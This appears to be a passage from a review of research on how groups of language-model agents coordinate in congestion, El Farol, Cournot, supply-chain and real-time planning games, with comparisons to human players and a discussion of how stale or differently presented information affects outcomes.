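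Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more often after the warning, but they kept changing roads, and their trips became only about 3 and 5 minutes longer. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering stopped it from getting stuck and cut the average trip under the warning from 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But more reasoning does not reliably make a group coordinate better, since GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck in all ten runs at its default reasoning level, including the five where it received only the tip.

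### How people played the same game

The researchers then recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20. Half the groups saw yesterday's travel times, and the other half saw the tip with the warning. In both conditions, 51% of choices went to the previously less crowded road and the average trip took 62 minutes, the same as if everyone had tossed a coin.

The individual players did have habits, though, rather than choosing at random. Some consistently took the road that had been less crowded and others avoided it, so their habits largely cancelled out. The agents' habits were much more alike. In the equation above, $k$ can be small even if many members of the group react strongly, provided they react in opposite directions.

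The comparison is inexact because the people had a few seconds to choose, earned a bonus for short trips, and were not instructed to anticipate others' reactions.

People also adapted to the agents. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, all given the warning, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. With 5 agents and 15 people, agents and people both averaged about 61 minutes. A few predictable agents do little harm in a varied group, because people move to the road the agents avoid.

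### Why the presentation of history matters

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, kept the game fixed and changed how the prompt recorded the past. In their first game, 18 agents based on GPT-4o chose between two routes for 40 rounds. Each route cost 210 points plus 10 for every driver on it, so nine agents take each route at equilibrium. The researchers tested eight kinds of record, which combined three choices:

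- a full transcript of the agent's exchanges, or a short summary of past rounds;
- the agent's payoffs, or how much more it would have earned on the best route;
- everyone's choices, or only the agent's own.

All eight included the previous round, so the age of the newest information did not vary.

The choice between transcript and summary had the clearest effect. In a typical round, the less crowded route carried only about 15% of the agents with transcripts, compared with about 40% with summaries. Play also moved closer to equilibrium over the 40 rounds when agents had summaries. Even with transcripts, each route averaged about nine agents over all rounds and runs, which matched the equilibrium although play did not settle there, much as in the Matching Pennies cycle.

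Goodyear and colleagues suggest, based on the agents' written reasoning, that agents given transcripts often considered only the latest round. If so, summaries helped because agents based their choices on more of the past, so the latest round had less influence. Fictitious play steadies a learner's responses in the same way. Agents also changed routes less often when they saw only their own choices.

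Some failures have nothing to do with delay. In a second game, a free link creates a third route that always costs an individual driver less than the other two, but when all the drivers take it, everyone's cost rises from 300 to 360. This is an example of Braess's paradox. Because the new route dominates the others, agents that best-reply to any report, however old, will all end up on it.

When agents had full transcripts with payoffs and everyone's choices, an average of only 4.7 of the 18 took the best route. When they instead had a summary of their own choices and what a better route would have earned, 17.7 took it, compared with 14.8 in an earlier experiment with people. The agents with full transcripts were failing to identify the best route, and fresher information would not have fixed that.

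### Competing for limited capacity

In the El Farol bar problem, people want to go to a bar only if it isn't too crowded. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, used a version in which three or four agents decide each round whether to request one unit of a resource that can serve only one or two of them. An agent wins a point if it requests and the total stays within capacity, or if it stays out and the others overload the resource. Otherwise it loses a point. The 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds. Prompts typically listed the total requests in the last five to ten rounds, always including the latest, so the delay was the same in every run.

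When four agents shared a resource with capacity for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. Agents that each requested the resource with probability one half would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the agents' personality descriptions and other settings, so model size may not explain the gap between larger and smaller models.

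Random choice is also a misleading standard for whether the agents reached equilibrium. Suppose the other three agents each request half the time. Requesting then wins with probability 1/2, because it needs at most one of the others to request, while staying out wins only if all three do, with probability 1/8. Any agent would therefore gain by requesting more often. If all the agents use the same probability $p$, neither action is better when

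$$1 - 3p^2 + p^3 = 0,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.65$. At this Nash equilibrium, the agents overload the resource in 57% of rounds, close to the rate for the smaller models. There are even equilibria with permanent overload. If the same three agents request every round, none of them gains by staying out, because the other two would then fit within capacity and staying out would lose the point too. A high overload rate therefore does not show that play failed to settle.

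It also doesn't show that agents oscillated. If all four had alternated in unison between requesting the resource and staying out, they would have overloaded it in only half of the rounds. In groups of three with capacity for one, the overload rate depended heavily on the personality in the prompt. The rate was 25% for agents described as cautious, 81% for those told to expect patterns to repeat, and 89% for optimists.

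Within these groups, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, which is evidence against Mori and Johnson's suggestion that similar reasoning makes agents act together. A simpler explanation for the overload is that most of these agents requested too often. Three independent agents that each request in 80% of rounds would overload a capacity of one about 90% of the time. However, correlation is a weak measure for agents that nearly always make the same choice.

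Groups can also react too little. According to *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents left capacity unused even when they all had evidence that it had grown.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) compared groups that received the same total amount of information about others' actions at a constant rate, mostly early in the game, or mostly late in the game. In the El Farol game, groups that received most of it late did worse than those that received it steadily. The difference between early and late was not statistically reliable in any game after correcting for multiple comparisons. The experiment does not measure the effect of older reports, because an agent that receives last round's actions only in the second half of a game still gets fresh information.

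### Settling at two different outcomes

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested agents based on Gemini Pro in a Cournot game and in a game where agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. The agents always responded to the previous round's results.

When the prompt told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, they settled at the Nash equilibrium, as the theory predicts for their Cournot game. An agent's best reply to a rival's output $x$ is $(15 - x)/2$, so if one agent moves away from the equilibrium output of 5, the other's best reply moves half as far in the opposite direction. If the information were $m$ rounds older, deviations would still halve, but only once every $m+1$ rounds.

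Agents behaved differently when they were instructed to seek the highest total profit over all rounds and the prompt made clear that they could gain together. Both started at an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, and the other followed after seeing the cut. By round 5 both were producing 3.75, the output that maximises their joint profit. In a test of the final rounds, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9 and 5.25 in round 10, when the other had little or no time left to respond.

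Delay should disrupt cooperation more than it disrupts the Nash equilibrium. Each agent earns about 28.1 per round when both cooperate and 25 at the Nash equilibrium. An agent that raises its output to 5.625 earns 31.6 per round until the other finds out. If both then return to the Nash output of 5, raising output from the first round of a ten-round game is more profitable than cooperating when the delay is at least four rounds. Yao and colleagues did not vary the delay, so this prediction is untested.

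Their bidding game suggests one way to prevent misunderstandings about timing. The prompt reminded each agent that its rival had chosen a bid before seeing the agent's latest one. In one run, an agent bid 0.1 while its rival bid 0.2. The agent reasoned that the rival would see the lower bid next time and might match it, so it kept its bid at 0.1 instead of retaliating. In the delayed Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an agent took the lack of a response as a sign of patience. The bidding prompt also explicitly advised agents to cooperate, so the experiment does not show how much the reminder helped on its own.

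Play became unstable when the prompt did not say how many rounds there would be. In larger groups, agents acted erratically if they saw only the sum of everyone's actions, even though the others affected their profits only through that sum.

### When the delay is built into the game

Supply chains have longer delays. In the Beer Game, a management exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order stock from the next in line. The further a player is from the customer, the more widely its orders tend to swing, which is called the bullwhip effect. Late deliveries contribute to this because a player who forgets about stock already on the way will order it again, overcorrecting as the Cournot firms did.

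*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) has language models play this game in a version where orders and shipments each take two weeks. It compares groups that can see everyone's stock with groups that cannot. Both kinds of group face the same delays, so the comparison tests the value of extra information, not the effect of delay.

Inconsistent decisions by the models could also cause the swings, apart from any delay. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) notes that language models can make different decisions from one run to the next even when demand and stock are identical. To isolate the effect of delay, an experiment would need to test each delay length many times with the same demand.

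### Plans that go stale during play

In real-time games, information becomes outdated while a model is thinking and while agents carry out its plan. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a single language model that plans for a whole team. The team members are therefore not independent learners, and a failure means that the plan no longer fits the game, not that agents are reacting to each other's old moves.

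The model writes a list of actions for each team member, with instructions to wait for a teammate or for some event where necessary. A small neural network then checks whether recent changes affect anything the remaining steps depend on, and triggers replanning if they do. The researchers compared this staleness detector with replanning at two fixed intervals and with no such check. They ran tests in the cooking game Overcooked, where they made agents drop items, scattered ingredients or moved agents without warning, and in the battle game Honor of Kings, where up to five heroes had to eliminate a chosen enemy.

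| When the model makes a new plan | Success in Overcooked with disruptions | Success in Honor of Kings |
|---|---|---|
| No staleness check | 82.3% | 71.4% |
| At fixed intervals (two settings) | 23.5% and 23.5% | 73.0% and 77.1% |
| When the detector finds the plan stale | 94.1% | 86.3% |

The detector made no difference in Overcooked without disruptions, as expected if it helps by catching outdated plans. The percentages for the disrupted version correspond to 16 successes in 17 attempts with the detector and 14 in 17 without it, a gap that could easily be chance. Results were also better with the detector in a larger test with a less fully trained planner, at 88.7% against 81.4%.

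Replanning at fixed intervals gave the team newer plans, but in Overcooked it did far worse than no staleness check. It also took about 17 or 42 seconds of computing time, depending on the interval, compared with 7 seconds with the detector. You et al. say the performance suffered because frequent new plans disrupt actions the agents have only partly completed. Changing the interval therefore changes both the age of the plan and the number of interruptions, so the results do not show how much harm comes from age alone.
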